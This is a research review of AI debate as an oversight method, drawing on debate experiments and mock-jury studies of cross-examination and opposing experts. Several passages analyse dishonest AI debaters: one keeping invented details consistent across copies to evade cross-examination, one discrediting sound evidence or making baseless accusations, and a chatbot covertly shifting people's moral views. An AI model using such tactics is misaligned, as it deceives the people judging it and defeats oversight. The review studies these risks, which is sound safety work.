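In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 and climate claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges asked the questions themselves. After both debaters had spoken in each of three rounds, the judge could question either of them or ask for clarification. But judges who heard a single adviser could question it too, so the higher accuracy in debate doesn't show that questioning helped.

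Questioning a lone adviser does not seem to be enough. Carro and colleagues describe consultancy as including questions from the judge, yet accuracy did not rise in their experiment, and Michael and colleagues' judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate. One likely reason is that a judge who doesn't know the subject doesn't know what to ask. The councillor can ask the first debater whether it is sure that the bus lane worked, but only somebody who has seen the figures would know to ask how many accidents there were on the next street.

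Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed conversations from a study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model was one reason. However, on factual exam questions, the conversations that ended in right answers had fewer turns from the person than those that ended in wrong ones (4.52 against 5.60 on average), and people did best when they asked the model nothing.

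Each further turn was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a right answer. At that rate, someone with a 70% chance of being right would have a 62% chance after five more turns. People presumably asked more when they found a question hard, so this doesn't mean that asking made them less accurate. The pattern also disappeared on questions about long stories that people had no time to read. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people succeeded on factual questions by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy would fail with a deceptive model.

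Their main experiment tested whether better questions would help. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received six checking questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate that particular answer.

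The checking questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74% (p = 0.19). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from three percentage points worse to one point better, so a useful benefit is unlikely under these conditions. An exploratory analysis suggests that the questions may have done harm. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by about the same amount, but when it was right, the group with checking questions moved towards it less. If this finding is reliable, the questions reduced trust in correct answers without reducing trust in wrong ones, which is worse than ordinary scepticism that reduces trust in both.

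One problem was the quality of the questions. For the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its checking questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after looking for evidence, and some said this was because they had found nothing to contradict them. A judge could make the same mistake with cross-examination, treating a debater as honest because badly chosen questions exposed nothing wrong.

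These results don't rule out a benefit from an opponent's questions. GPT-4 was checking its own answers and had no reason to look for the most damaging question, whereas an opponent gains by finding it. The participants also had to research the replies themselves, but in cross-examination the debater being questioned has to answer.

### Replies that made no difference

Cross-examination would add little if most of an opponent's value came from its first objection. No human experiment has tested this, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, removing the rebuttals after the critic's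 first statement made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

The result concerns further speeches, not questions that a debater must answer. It also comes from tasks where a judge can check an objection directly, for example by working through a program with a particular input. The debaters could take whichever side they believed in, so they had less reason to dodge than the dishonest debaters at OpenAI. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful in training. They also let the judge ask questions in preliminary runs with one AI model and found no significant effect on accuracy, which they describe as consistent with Khan and colleagues' results.

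*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a research summary, describes a critic that correctly pointed out that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection because of a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain. In that pairing of models, the judge had done its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16–31% with one. People may behave differently, but a quoted contradiction can help a human judge only if she compares it with the argument.

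### What a contradiction is evidence of

The case for cross-examination depends on the assumption that honest debaters can answer consistently and dishonest ones can't. This is plausible when a dishonest argument relies on two meanings of a word such as "density", because the honest debater needs only one. Lawyers draw a similar inference when a witness contradicts herself, but copies of an AI allow a cleaner test because they start with the same information and can't coordinate their answers.

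Copies of an honest debater can still contradict each other by accident. If a dishonest debater's copies choose between two meanings at random, an opponent who asks ten times has a 99.8% chance of getting a contradiction. If an honest debater's copies each give the intended answer 95% of the time, the chance is still 40%. Because the rules let the opponent choose which answers to show, the judge can't tell whether the copies disagree rarely or often. A judge who initially put the chance of dishonesty at 50% should raise it only to 71% after seeing a contradiction.

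Even that estimate is too high if most dishonest debaters don't rely on ambiguity. If only one in five does, and the others make mistakes as often as honest ones, the estimate is 56%, hardly better than guessing. Showing the judge all ten answers would help. If she counted a contradiction only when at least two of the ten differed from the rest, the estimate would be 75%. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report raised a related problem, which is that an opponent could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that honest copies would probably disagree.

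Questions about details might expose invented evidence, which an argument map or a neutral rewrite would not do. Suppose the second debater made up the town-wide fall in accidents. If its copies were each asked how many accidents there were on Station Road, they would have to invent numbers, which would probably differ. But copies of an honest debater that remembered the total and had forgotten the figures for individual streets might also give different numbers, unless they admitted that they didn't know. A debater trained under cross-examination could also learn to decide on its invented details in advance, or to choose numbers that its copies would also choose, so that its false argument stayed consistent.

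A contradiction can also be real but irrelevant. If the second debater's copies disagreed about whether fuel prices rose in March or April, the councillor might turn against an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on the month. Consistency under questioning would then be a new surface cue. To test this, researchers could give judges sound and unsound arguments, and expose a contradiction about an irrelevant detail in half of each. If judges accepted fewer arguments of both kinds when a contradiction was exposed, questioning would have had only a scepticism effect.

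Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that one debater is completely honest, so anyone caught lying or misleading should lose. They acknowledge that this may be false, but argue that honesty will still be the best strategy if judges who assume it prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy. They are unsure how the assumption would affect training, and worry that debaters may struggle to learn honesty if judges reward only complete honesty and not small improvements. The councillor, however, has to act on a single debate, and if both debaters are willing to mislead her, catching one in a lie doesn't make the other right.

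## Cross-examination and opposing experts in court

Courts used cross-examination and opposing experts long before anyone proposed debates between machines, and psychologists have tested both in controlled experiments. Students or members of the public act as mock jurors, who follow a simulated trial and give a verdict. Like the councillor, a mock juror hears advocates disagree about a subject she doesn't know and can't check what they tell her.

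Most of these experiments test assumptions that the US Supreme Court made in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of the courtroom. If some got in anyway, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (Austin, 2013) reviews the research on these safeguards and adds two experiments.

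### Sensitivity and scepticism

In the usual experiment, an expert witness presents a study that supports one side. Some jurors hear about a well-designed study, and others hear about the same study with a flaw. The flawed version often lacks a control group, so it can't show what would have happened anyway. The case for the bus lane has this flaw because it gives no figures for streets without a lane. The researchers also vary whether jurors get a safeguard, such as a cross-examination about the study's methods.

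If the safeguard lowers jurors' ratings of only the flawed version, jury researchers call the result a sensitivity effect (a higher d'). If it lowers ratings of both versions equally, they call it a scepticism effect (a shift in c alone).

In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer questioned him about how subjective his interpretations were and whether irrelevant information could have biased him. They may have been right to trust him less, but the experiment used only one version of the evidence, so it doesn't show whether they would have kept trusting an expert with better evidence.

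Without help, people notice few of the flaws in a scientific study. In McAuliff and Duckworth's *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), mock jurors rated a study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the study. Researchers disagree about whether jurors notice missing control groups. Austin thinks they can, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a review by a psychologist who worked on many of these experiments, lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors overlooked.

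### Questions about the science

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, tested cross-examination in a case about a hostile work environment. Undergraduates heard a psychologist describe research that either had or lacked construct validity, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure. A lawyer then questioned her about either her qualifications or her methods. The questions about methods did not help the undergraduates tell good research from bad. The undergraduates were less persuaded when the psychologist's research used students instead of workers. Austin classes this as a mental shortcut, but it can be sensible, since students may not behave like people at work.

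Austin and Kovera got a better result in an experiment they published in 2015. Their expert testified about the reliability of eyewitnesses, using a study that either had or lacked a control group. Some undergraduates heard a long cross-examination that explained the study's methods, and others heard one that only attacked the expert's credentials. Those who heard the explanation rated the study as more valid when it had a control group, while the others rated both versions highly. But the explanation changed neither their verdicts nor their views of how strong the evidence was. Austin adds that the students noticed the missing control group to some extent without help, so the questions strengthened a judgement they could already make. Some may also have learned about control groups in psychology courses.

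Her own experiment, which she later published with Kovera under the name Chorn, used members of the public and less familiar flaws. Participants watched a 75-minute video of a trial in which a man sued a school board for keeping him in remedial classes until he was 17. A psychologist had given him an IQ score of 74 in kindergarten, and state law allowed remedial classes for anyone who scored 75 or below. In one version, the psychologist tested every child without expecting any particular result. In another, she tested only children who the school thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the scores. In a third, the test itself was less reliable. The cross-examination either explained these issues or left them out.

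Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* reports that the explanation given in cross-examination did not help the 192 jurors who heard the psychologist. Jurors had little reason to reject the less reliable test, because the psychologist described its reliability as average. The result on validity is harder to explain, because she admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid. Chorn and Kovera say it is unclear what else a cross-examination could include.

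The experiment could still have missed a useful benefit. Its 192 jurors were spread over nine conditions, about 21 in each. With groups that small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the explanation widened the gap between ratings of good and flawed testing by about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect.

The jury in these experiments also hears a lawyer who knows what to ask. When Austin gave 95 real attorneys a summary of the same case, only 34% of those who read about the biased testing wrote a question that addressed the problem. Some misread a reliability score of about 0.7 as an error rate of nearly 30%. An AI debater that knows statistics well would probably do better, but it would also question sound studies. In an earlier experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, attorneys challenged the design of a good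 study as often as that of a flawed one.

### Juries with a strong and a weak expert

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to a debate by giving jurors two experts who disagreed. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them an audio recording of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's colon cancer. The strong expert's study on rats had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, while the weak expert's study lacked all three. Each expert testified for the plaintiff in half the trials and for the defence in the other half.

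Lawyers asked both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weak expert's study. The table shows how credible jurors found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Questions to the weak expert | Expert rated | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
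| Credentials and pay only | weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Also the flaws in his study | strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Also the flaws in his study | weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Jurors who heard about the flaws ended up trusting the weak expert less and the strong one more, which is a sensitivity effect. Just after the testimony, though, they found the two experts almost equally credible. The difference emerged only during discussion, which lasted up to half an hour, so the same questions might help a councillor who decides alone much less.

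The effect on verdicts is also uncertain. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 means complete confidence in the side with the strong expert. In their statistical model, the questions about flaws added an estimated 4.2 points, but because the model includes interactions, this figure applies only at particular values of the other variables. The plain averages differ by one point both before discussion (16.3 against 15.3) and after it (17.5 against 16.5). Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better science supported, which is surprisingly few given that the individual scores suggest most jurors favoured it.

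Another problem with applying the result to AI debate is that only the weak expert faced the extra questions, so a juror could have done well by siding with whichever expert had faced less criticism. An earlier experiment by Salerno and McCauley, which the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises, had a similar weakness. Half of its 55 students heard both experts cross-examined, but only the low-quality expert faced questions about method.

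### A second expert

An opposing expert is the courtroom's equivalent of a second debater. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this safeguard in a case about child sexual abuse. One expert presented a study that either was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some jurors heard no opposing expert, some heard one who didn't discuss the study's methods, and some heard one who criticised them.

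According to Austin, verdicts moved towards the opposing expert's side whether or not the original study was sound. The expert's criticism did not help jurors identify the study's flaws either. Levett and Kovera therefore found that the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical, but not more sensitive to the quality of the study.

Their next experiment, in 2009, used a sexual harassment case in which an expert presented a study with or without a control group. Jurors again trusted this expert less after an opposing expert testified. But when the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one and its presenter as more competent. This slight gain in sensitivity to the study's quality did not affect their verdicts.

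Some loss of trust is reasonable when experts disagree. Suppose two experts each independently have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they give opposite answers. One of them must be wrong, and nothing distinguishes them, so a juror should lower her trust in each from 80% to 50%. The jurors in 2008 went wrong because they had further information about the quality of the research and didn't use it.

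An opposing expert can undo good teaching. Austin describes a study by Cutler and Penrod in which an expert explained what makes eyewitnesses more or less reliable. Jurors who heard only this expert paid more attention to the conditions in which the witness saw the crime. When a second expert pointed out the limits of the research, jurors became more sceptical of the witness and less attentive to those conditions. Devenport and Cutler found that an opposing expert also lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science. Someone who judges AI debates every day might likewise come to distrust AI arguments in general.

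The National Science Foundation funded research in 2005 on whether jurors distrust an opposing expert because she works for one side or because the experts disagree. If they distrust her because of her role, a neutral expert might help. Austin and Kovera tested court-appointed experts and found that jurors did not evaluate the science any better, though only 71% had noticed who hired the expert.

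These findings don't contradict the experiments in which people judged more accurately after a debate. A juror who distrusts both experts can decide that the plaintiff hasn't proved his case, but a debate judge has to pick a side.

### Does teaching explain the results?

The more successful experiments suggest that questions help when they teach jurors what a flaw means for the conclusion, while attacks alone lower their trust in everyone. The table compares attempts to explain a flaw.

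| Experiment | Who explained the flaw | Flaw | Did jurors separate good from bad science better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera and colleagues | cross-examiner | poor construct validity | No |
| Levett and Kovera, 2008 | opposing expert | no control group, or a confound | No, but they became more sceptical |
| Levett and Kovera, 2009 | opposing expert | no control group | Slightly, in ratings but not verdicts |
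| Austin and Kovera, 2015 | cross-examiner, at length | no control group | Yes, in ratings but not verdicts |
| Jones and Kovera, 2015 | opposing expert with a visual demonstration | flaws in the other expert's study | Yes |
| Salerno and colleagues | cross-examiner | no control group, unrealistic doses, no peer review | Yes, mainly after discussion |
| Chorn and Kovera, 2019 | cross-examiner | biased testing, or lower reliability | No |

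Jones and Kovera's experiment is the best support for the teaching explanation. Their opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how each undermined its conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science presents this as the exception among studies of opposing experts. The result suggests that argument maps may also help, because they can show a judge which step lacks support.

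Teaching does not explain all the results in the table, though. Chorn and Kovera's cross-examiner explained the flaw and connected it to the test in question, but jurors still didn't use the information. Most of the successes involve a missing control group, so they share a type of flaw at least as much as a type of explanation. Austin similarly concludes that these safeguards may work only for flaws that people without scientific training can easily understand. In Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment, the safeguard failed even when the flaw was a missing control group, so an easy flaw doesn't guarantee success.

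Evidence is also mixed on whether attacks lower trust in everyone. In a mock rape trial by Kassin and colleagues, a lawyer asked an expert a question that implied a damaging accusation. Jurors trusted her less whether she admitted it, denied it or never answered because the lawyer withdrew the question. An AI debater could exploit this by asking, without any reason to suspect it, whether its opponent had invented its figures. But students in Austin and Kovera's study still rated the science highly after hearing an attack on the expert's credentials.

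Attacking testimony can also improve people's judgement of it without teaching them anything. Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson studied the cross-examination of eyewitnesses who had identified a suspect correctly or incorrectly. Jurors believed the accurate witnesses more and the inaccurate ones less when the questions were leading rather than neutral, although they felt less able to tell the two apart. The leading questions probably helped because the witnesses' answers contained clues to their accuracy. A fluent AI debater's answers might not contain such clues unless the questions are designed to make its saved copies contradict one another.

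Jurors did show some sense of which contradictions matter. In work by Berman, Narby and Cutler, they convicted less often when a witness was inconsistent about the criminal than about the crime scene. The councillor might therefore give little weight to a debater's mistake about the month when fuel prices rose.

Even when an explanation works, the judge may not act on it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* found that people eligible for jury service could tell strong expert testimony from weak, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. A study that asked debate judges only to rate the arguments could therefore overstate how much a technique improves their decisions.

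The timing of the explanation also matters. Ramirez and colleagues tested a standard judicial instruction about eyewitness reliability. Jurors paid more attention to viewing conditions if they heard the instruction before the evidence, but not if they heard it afterwards. In a second experiment, the instruction only made jurors more sceptical. The evidence for teaching debate judges in advance is therefore weak, but an organiser could easily try it, for example by explaining control groups before the bus lane debate begins.

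Kovera and her collaborators ran most of these experiments and published several of the failures. Other groups would need to repeat the successes, preferably with larger samples and with the type of flaw held constant when the explanation changes.

### Credentials and difficult language

Jurors who can't follow scientific testimony tend to rely on their impressions of the expert. In *Complex scientific testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), mock jurors watched a video of two scientists testifying about whether PCBs had made a plaintiff ill. One expert had either impressive or modest credentials and spoke either in jargon or in plain language. Impressive credentials made him more persuasive only when he used jargon. Jurors who heard plain language relied on what he said. In a follow-up by Cooper and Neuhaus, jurors distrusted a highly paid expert who testified often, but only when his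 testimony was complex.

These two experiments are some of the best human evidence for rewriting debates in a neutral style, because the same information affected jurors differently when it was put in simpler words. They show that plain language can weaken one surface cue, but they didn't test whether it helps jurors find flaws, since neither varied the quality of the science.

Publication can also work as a credential. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, jurors presented with a study that lacked a control group thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if the study had been published. A judge who is told that one debater's source is peer-reviewed may give it the same undeserved credit.

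Credentials also affected jurors' discussions. In Salerno and colleagues' study, about 80% of what jurors said about the experts concerned the science, and 14% concerned things like credentials and pay. Where the lawyers had exposed the weak expert's flaws, juries did better when members who already favoured the strong expert talked more about credentials and pay alongside the science. These members were apparently more persuasive because they gave jurors who hadn't followed the science another reason to agree. The experts' credentials were equally good, so such remarks can't have been evidence about who was right.

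### From the witness box to AI debate

An expert witness's face, voice and career can mislead jurors. Researchers may show mock jurors a photograph of the expert, as *The Message or the Messenger* did. Two copies of one AI model don't differ in these ways, so a debate organiser can remove some of the misleading cues by leaving both debaters unnamed. But an AI debater can still sound authoritative by writing like a professor and citing published studies.

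Jurors may also trust experts because a judge let them testify. According to Austin, people are less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one. Nobody screens the evidence in an AI debate unless the organiser arranges it, so someone judging a debate would be badly mistaken to assume that the evidence had been screened.

AI debaters can produce far more text than witnesses can. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments, whether strong or weak, while those who might have to sit it responded to the quality of the arguments. The councillor presumably cares about her decision, but if each debater sent her thirty objections, she might not have time to examine them all and could end up counting them.

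A court can't replay testimony in simpler words, but an organiser can rewrite a debate or have a debater explain a flaw again with a diagram. This makes it easy to provide the kind of help that Jones and Kovera found effective, and also easy to provide misleading lessons. For example, the debater in favour of the bus lane could patiently explain that its opponent's comparison is worthless because nobody assigned the lane to a street at random. Random assignment does matter in science, but its absence here doesn't explain why accidents fell by a quarter on streets without a lane.

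In most of the cross-examination experiments, the questions exposed real flaws without discrediting good studies. A debater trained to win would try to discredit both good and flawed studies. Suppose judges at first accept 70% of flawed arguments and 70% of sound ones. If a clear explanation of a real flaw lowers acceptance of the flawed arguments to 40%, and an equally clear explanation of an imaginary flaw lowers acceptance of the sound ones to 45%, d' rises only from 0 to 0.13. The judges would be following the explanations but would hardly have improved at telling whether they were correct.

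## Moral arguments, where there is no answer key

In the jury experiments, the researchers knew which study had the flaw, and most of the debate experiments used questions with a known answer. But moral questions have no answer key that both sides accept. Suppose the councillor's town wants to publish the names of residents who owe it money, and two AI debaters argue about whether that would be wrong. A researcher who marks one verdict as correct learns only how many judges agree with her.

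Counting how many people an argument persuades doesn't help either, because AI systems can argue persuasively for opposite conclusions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with people who had rated the act from 1 to 9. The chatbot was instructed to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without revealing this aim.

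In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 130 people judged whether it is appropriate to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. ChatGPT then argued against each person's judgement. About 32% reversed their judgement in the trolley case and 37% in the footbridge case. Everyone received a counterargument, so these figures include people who would have changed their minds anyway when asked again. But if either case has a right answer, ChatGPT argued against it to everyone who had chosen it.

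### Substitutes for the key

Researchers can still learn something about moral judgement by holding one thing fixed and changing another.

| Method | What stays fixed | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong and a weak argument | The conclusion | People respond to something besides the conclusion | Whether they respond to soundness or to tone, vocabulary or familiarity |
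| A planted logical flaw | The conclusion and, as far as possible, length and style | People notice that flaw | Whether the premises are true |
| A change of order or wording | The content | The verdict doesn't depend on that feature of the presentation | Whether the verdict is right |

The first method depends on how the researcher decides which argument is strong. If she picks the one that convinced more people in a trial run, she is measuring persuasiveness again. The last method can reveal a bad judge, but passing it doesn't prove that a judge is good, since someone who always sides with the town council will give the same verdict however the arguments are ordered or worded.

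Experts can also write a key. For MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning in AI systems, professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should contain, and an AI judge checks answers against the list. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule about how general they should be. Rewriting them raised the AI systems' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers hadn't changed. When AI systems wrote their own lists, they also included many considerations missing from the philosophers' lists. Human judges scored this way could lose points because of how an expert worded a criterion, and earn nothing for a good reason the expert had missed.

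*Discerning What Matters* (2025) instead scores moral answers on separate skills, such as noticing what is morally relevant and giving it the right weight. On a set of new cases, professional philosophers did about as well as people without philosophical training. Either their expertise doesn't help with such cases, or the scores don't measure how it helps.

### Two arguments about a list of names

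Here are two arguments that publishing the debtors' names would be wrong, each 31 words long.

- Publishing a debtor's name punishes her. It is wrong to punish anyone without first hearing her side. The town would hear nobody before publishing. So publishing the names would be wrong.
- Publishing the names would expose private matters without justification. It is wrong for any town to expose private matters without justification, whatever people owe. So publishing the names would be wrong.

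The second argument begs the question, meaning it assumes what it is supposed to prove. The town believes that unpaid bills justify publication, and the debate is about whether they do. Only someone who already rejects the town's view would accept the words "without justification" in the first sentence. The argument is logically valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it gives an undecided councillor no reason to accept that conclusion.

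She can examine the first argument before deciding whether publication is wrong. She can ask whether publication is a punishment and whether the town could write to the debtors first. She may then decide that the argument fails.

To test judges with this pair, a researcher should ask whether the premises would give an undecided person a reason to accept the conclusion. If she asked only whether publication is wrong, a judge who recognised the circular argument but opposed publication anyway would look as though it had fooled him. The researcher also needs a similar pair of arguments in favour of publication, so that each judge assesses some conclusions he likes and some he doesn't. Suppose the results are these:

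| Conclusion | Accept the argument without the flaw | Accept the circular argument | Discrimination (d') | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with it | 85% | 75% | 0.36 | −0.86 |
| Judge disagrees with it | 50% | 35% | 0.39 | +0.19 |

These judges accept far more arguments for conclusions they like, but they notice the flaw about equally well on both sides. A good technique would raise d' in both rows. If it raised d' only in the second row, it would have taught people to find faults only in their opponents' arguments.

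Even a high d' would show only that judges can recognise circular arguments. The argument without the planted flaw may still be unsound, for example if publishing a name isn't a punishment. People can also disagree about whether an argument is circular. If the second argument said that publication "violates the debtors' right to privacy", some readers would say it assumes the disputed point, and others that people have such a right whatever one thinks about this list. A researcher therefore has to plant fairly obvious flaws rather than the debatable ones that an AI system trained to win would learn to use.

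### A strong and a weak defence of a taboo

In an experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), 142 people from a Harvard pool of volunteers read a story in which an adult brother and sister have consensual sex once, use two kinds of contraception and keep it secret. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this wasn't wrong, and rated how acceptable the siblings' behavior was, with or without extra time to reflect. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had the extra time.

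If this result were reliable, an organiser could improve judgement just by making people wait. But the two arguments differ in more than logic. Sýkora, Herec and colleagues reproduce both in full in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. Each has about 115 words, so length can't explain the result. The strong argument is that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent unhealthy children, so disgust alone can't justify condemning a couple who used contraception. The weak one is that sex expresses love, that more of it between siblings would put more love into the world, and that all siblings should try it once. The strong argument sounds scientific, while the weak one gives advice that most readers would find repellent. People could therefore prefer the strong argument without noticing any flaw in the weak one.

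The arguments also have slightly different conclusions. The strong one shows at most that disgust isn't a sufficient reason to condemn the siblings, so a careful reader could accept all of it and still condemn them for another reason, such as the risk to their family. Her low rating would then count as a failure to respond to a strong argument.

Sýkora and colleagues published their plan in advance, then repeated the experiment with 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno, using translations of the same story and arguments. They had calculated that they needed 352 people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

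| Time to reflect | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The delay did not change the strong argument's advantage. The rough 95% interval for the delay's effect is −0.6 to +0.6 points, whereas an effect as large as the original study's would be about 1.2 points on this scale. However, 35% of the students gave the lowest possible rating, so many of them may have held a view that no short argument could change. Sýkora and colleagues note that ratings were much lower than in the original study and suspect that their students were less liberal.

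The published article, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), adds a second preregistered replication with 717 Czech students. This time the strong argument persuaded people very slightly more than the weak one, but the two-minute delay again made no difference. The two replications remove the main evidence that a delay helps people tell a good moral argument from a bad one. Both used the same story and arguments, so a delay could still help with other moral questions.

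Reflection may also change moral judgements without improving them. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues found that people who had first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian judgements, favouring the greatest total benefit. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate work from this paper, one of which found no such effect of the puzzles. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules but no more to consequences. Calling either change an improvement requires first deciding which moral theory is right.

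There is also some evidence that extra time can bring people's ratings of arguments closer to what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* reports this pattern for climate-sceptical arguments, but extra time had no significant effect on ratings of the opposing arguments.

### Reflection and the order of dilemmas

Order and wording give a cleaner test because nobody has to decide which argument is strong. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. About half of each group had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and use that time to think about arguments for and against the action, and about how they would respond if the case were slightly different or worded differently. This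 instruction goes further than consider-the-opposite because it names the biases that the experiment measures.

Each participant saw two cases in random order. One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other was either Push, in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a person in front of it, or Drop, in which someone stops it by dropping a person through a trapdoor. On a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, people rated Switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The share who rated Push and Switch equally bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

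People who were told to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the others. They were also less likely to rate their two cases as equally bad (39% compared with 54%). But the order of the cases influenced both groups about as much. The comparison included 1,360 people, which gave the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect if reflection had halved the influence of order, so reflection could still have a smaller benefit.

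Expertise didn't help either. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases as equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The other philosophers shifted less, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said their opinions had been stable before the experiment were just as susceptible to the order of the cases.

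Two further cases tested the effect of wording. In one, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. In the first case they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, and 32% chose it when the same options gave the number who would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

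These numbers are evidence of error even without an answer key. Each philosopher was randomly assigned one wording, so at least 47 of every 100 would presumably have answered differently if they had read the other. If there is one right answer, each of those 47 would be wrong under one of the two wordings. If both options are equally good, nobody is wrong, but those 47 chose because of the wording rather than any moral reason.

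One objection is that the two wordings don't mean the same thing. Somebody could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on this bias should then have shown a smaller effect, since they know the numbers are meant to be exact. Order could also matter for good reasons. Someone who has just condemned pushing a person to his death may notice for the first time that Switch also kills somebody, and rate it more harshly because she has learned something. If so, she should still rate Switch more harshly the next time, even if she sees it first, but a study with one session can't check that.

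### Reactions to moral arguments written by AI

Recent studies of AI-written moral arguments provide more evidence about who changes their mind than about which features of an argument persuade them. In the trolley experiment with ChatGPT, neither general trust in AI nor previous use of language models predicted who would reverse a judgement. Older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to accept ChatGPT's argument in the footbridge case, perhaps because they found it harder to evaluate or just relied on it to save effort.

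In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants explained afterwards how they had reacted when an AI system or a group of people disagreed with their moral judgement. Some said the system's reasoning had made them try to be more rational. One participant agreed with the system because it had cited moral and ethical norms, and said it had led them to think of the case as murder. Others pointed out that the system has no empathy. People often don't know what changed their minds, so these accounts are weak evidence about what did. But the word "murder" could affect a verdict on its own, because it already implies the killing was wrong.

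Zhu and Lazar also cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which an AI system rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Perceived expertise measures the impression an answer makes, and both sides in a debate could sound equally expert. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that AI systems explained their choices in six different dilemmas with almost the same mature, principled reasoning, and that some gave such explanations for choices that didn't match them. A human judge who took principled language as a sign of careful thought would therefore learn little about the argument from it.

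People rated about 1% of the AI-written arguments analysed in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), and their average ratings correlated 0.58 with an AI system's scores for how utilitarian the arguments were. People can therefore recognise to some extent what kind of moral argument they are reading, but these ratings don't show whether they can tell a good utilitarian argument from a bad one.

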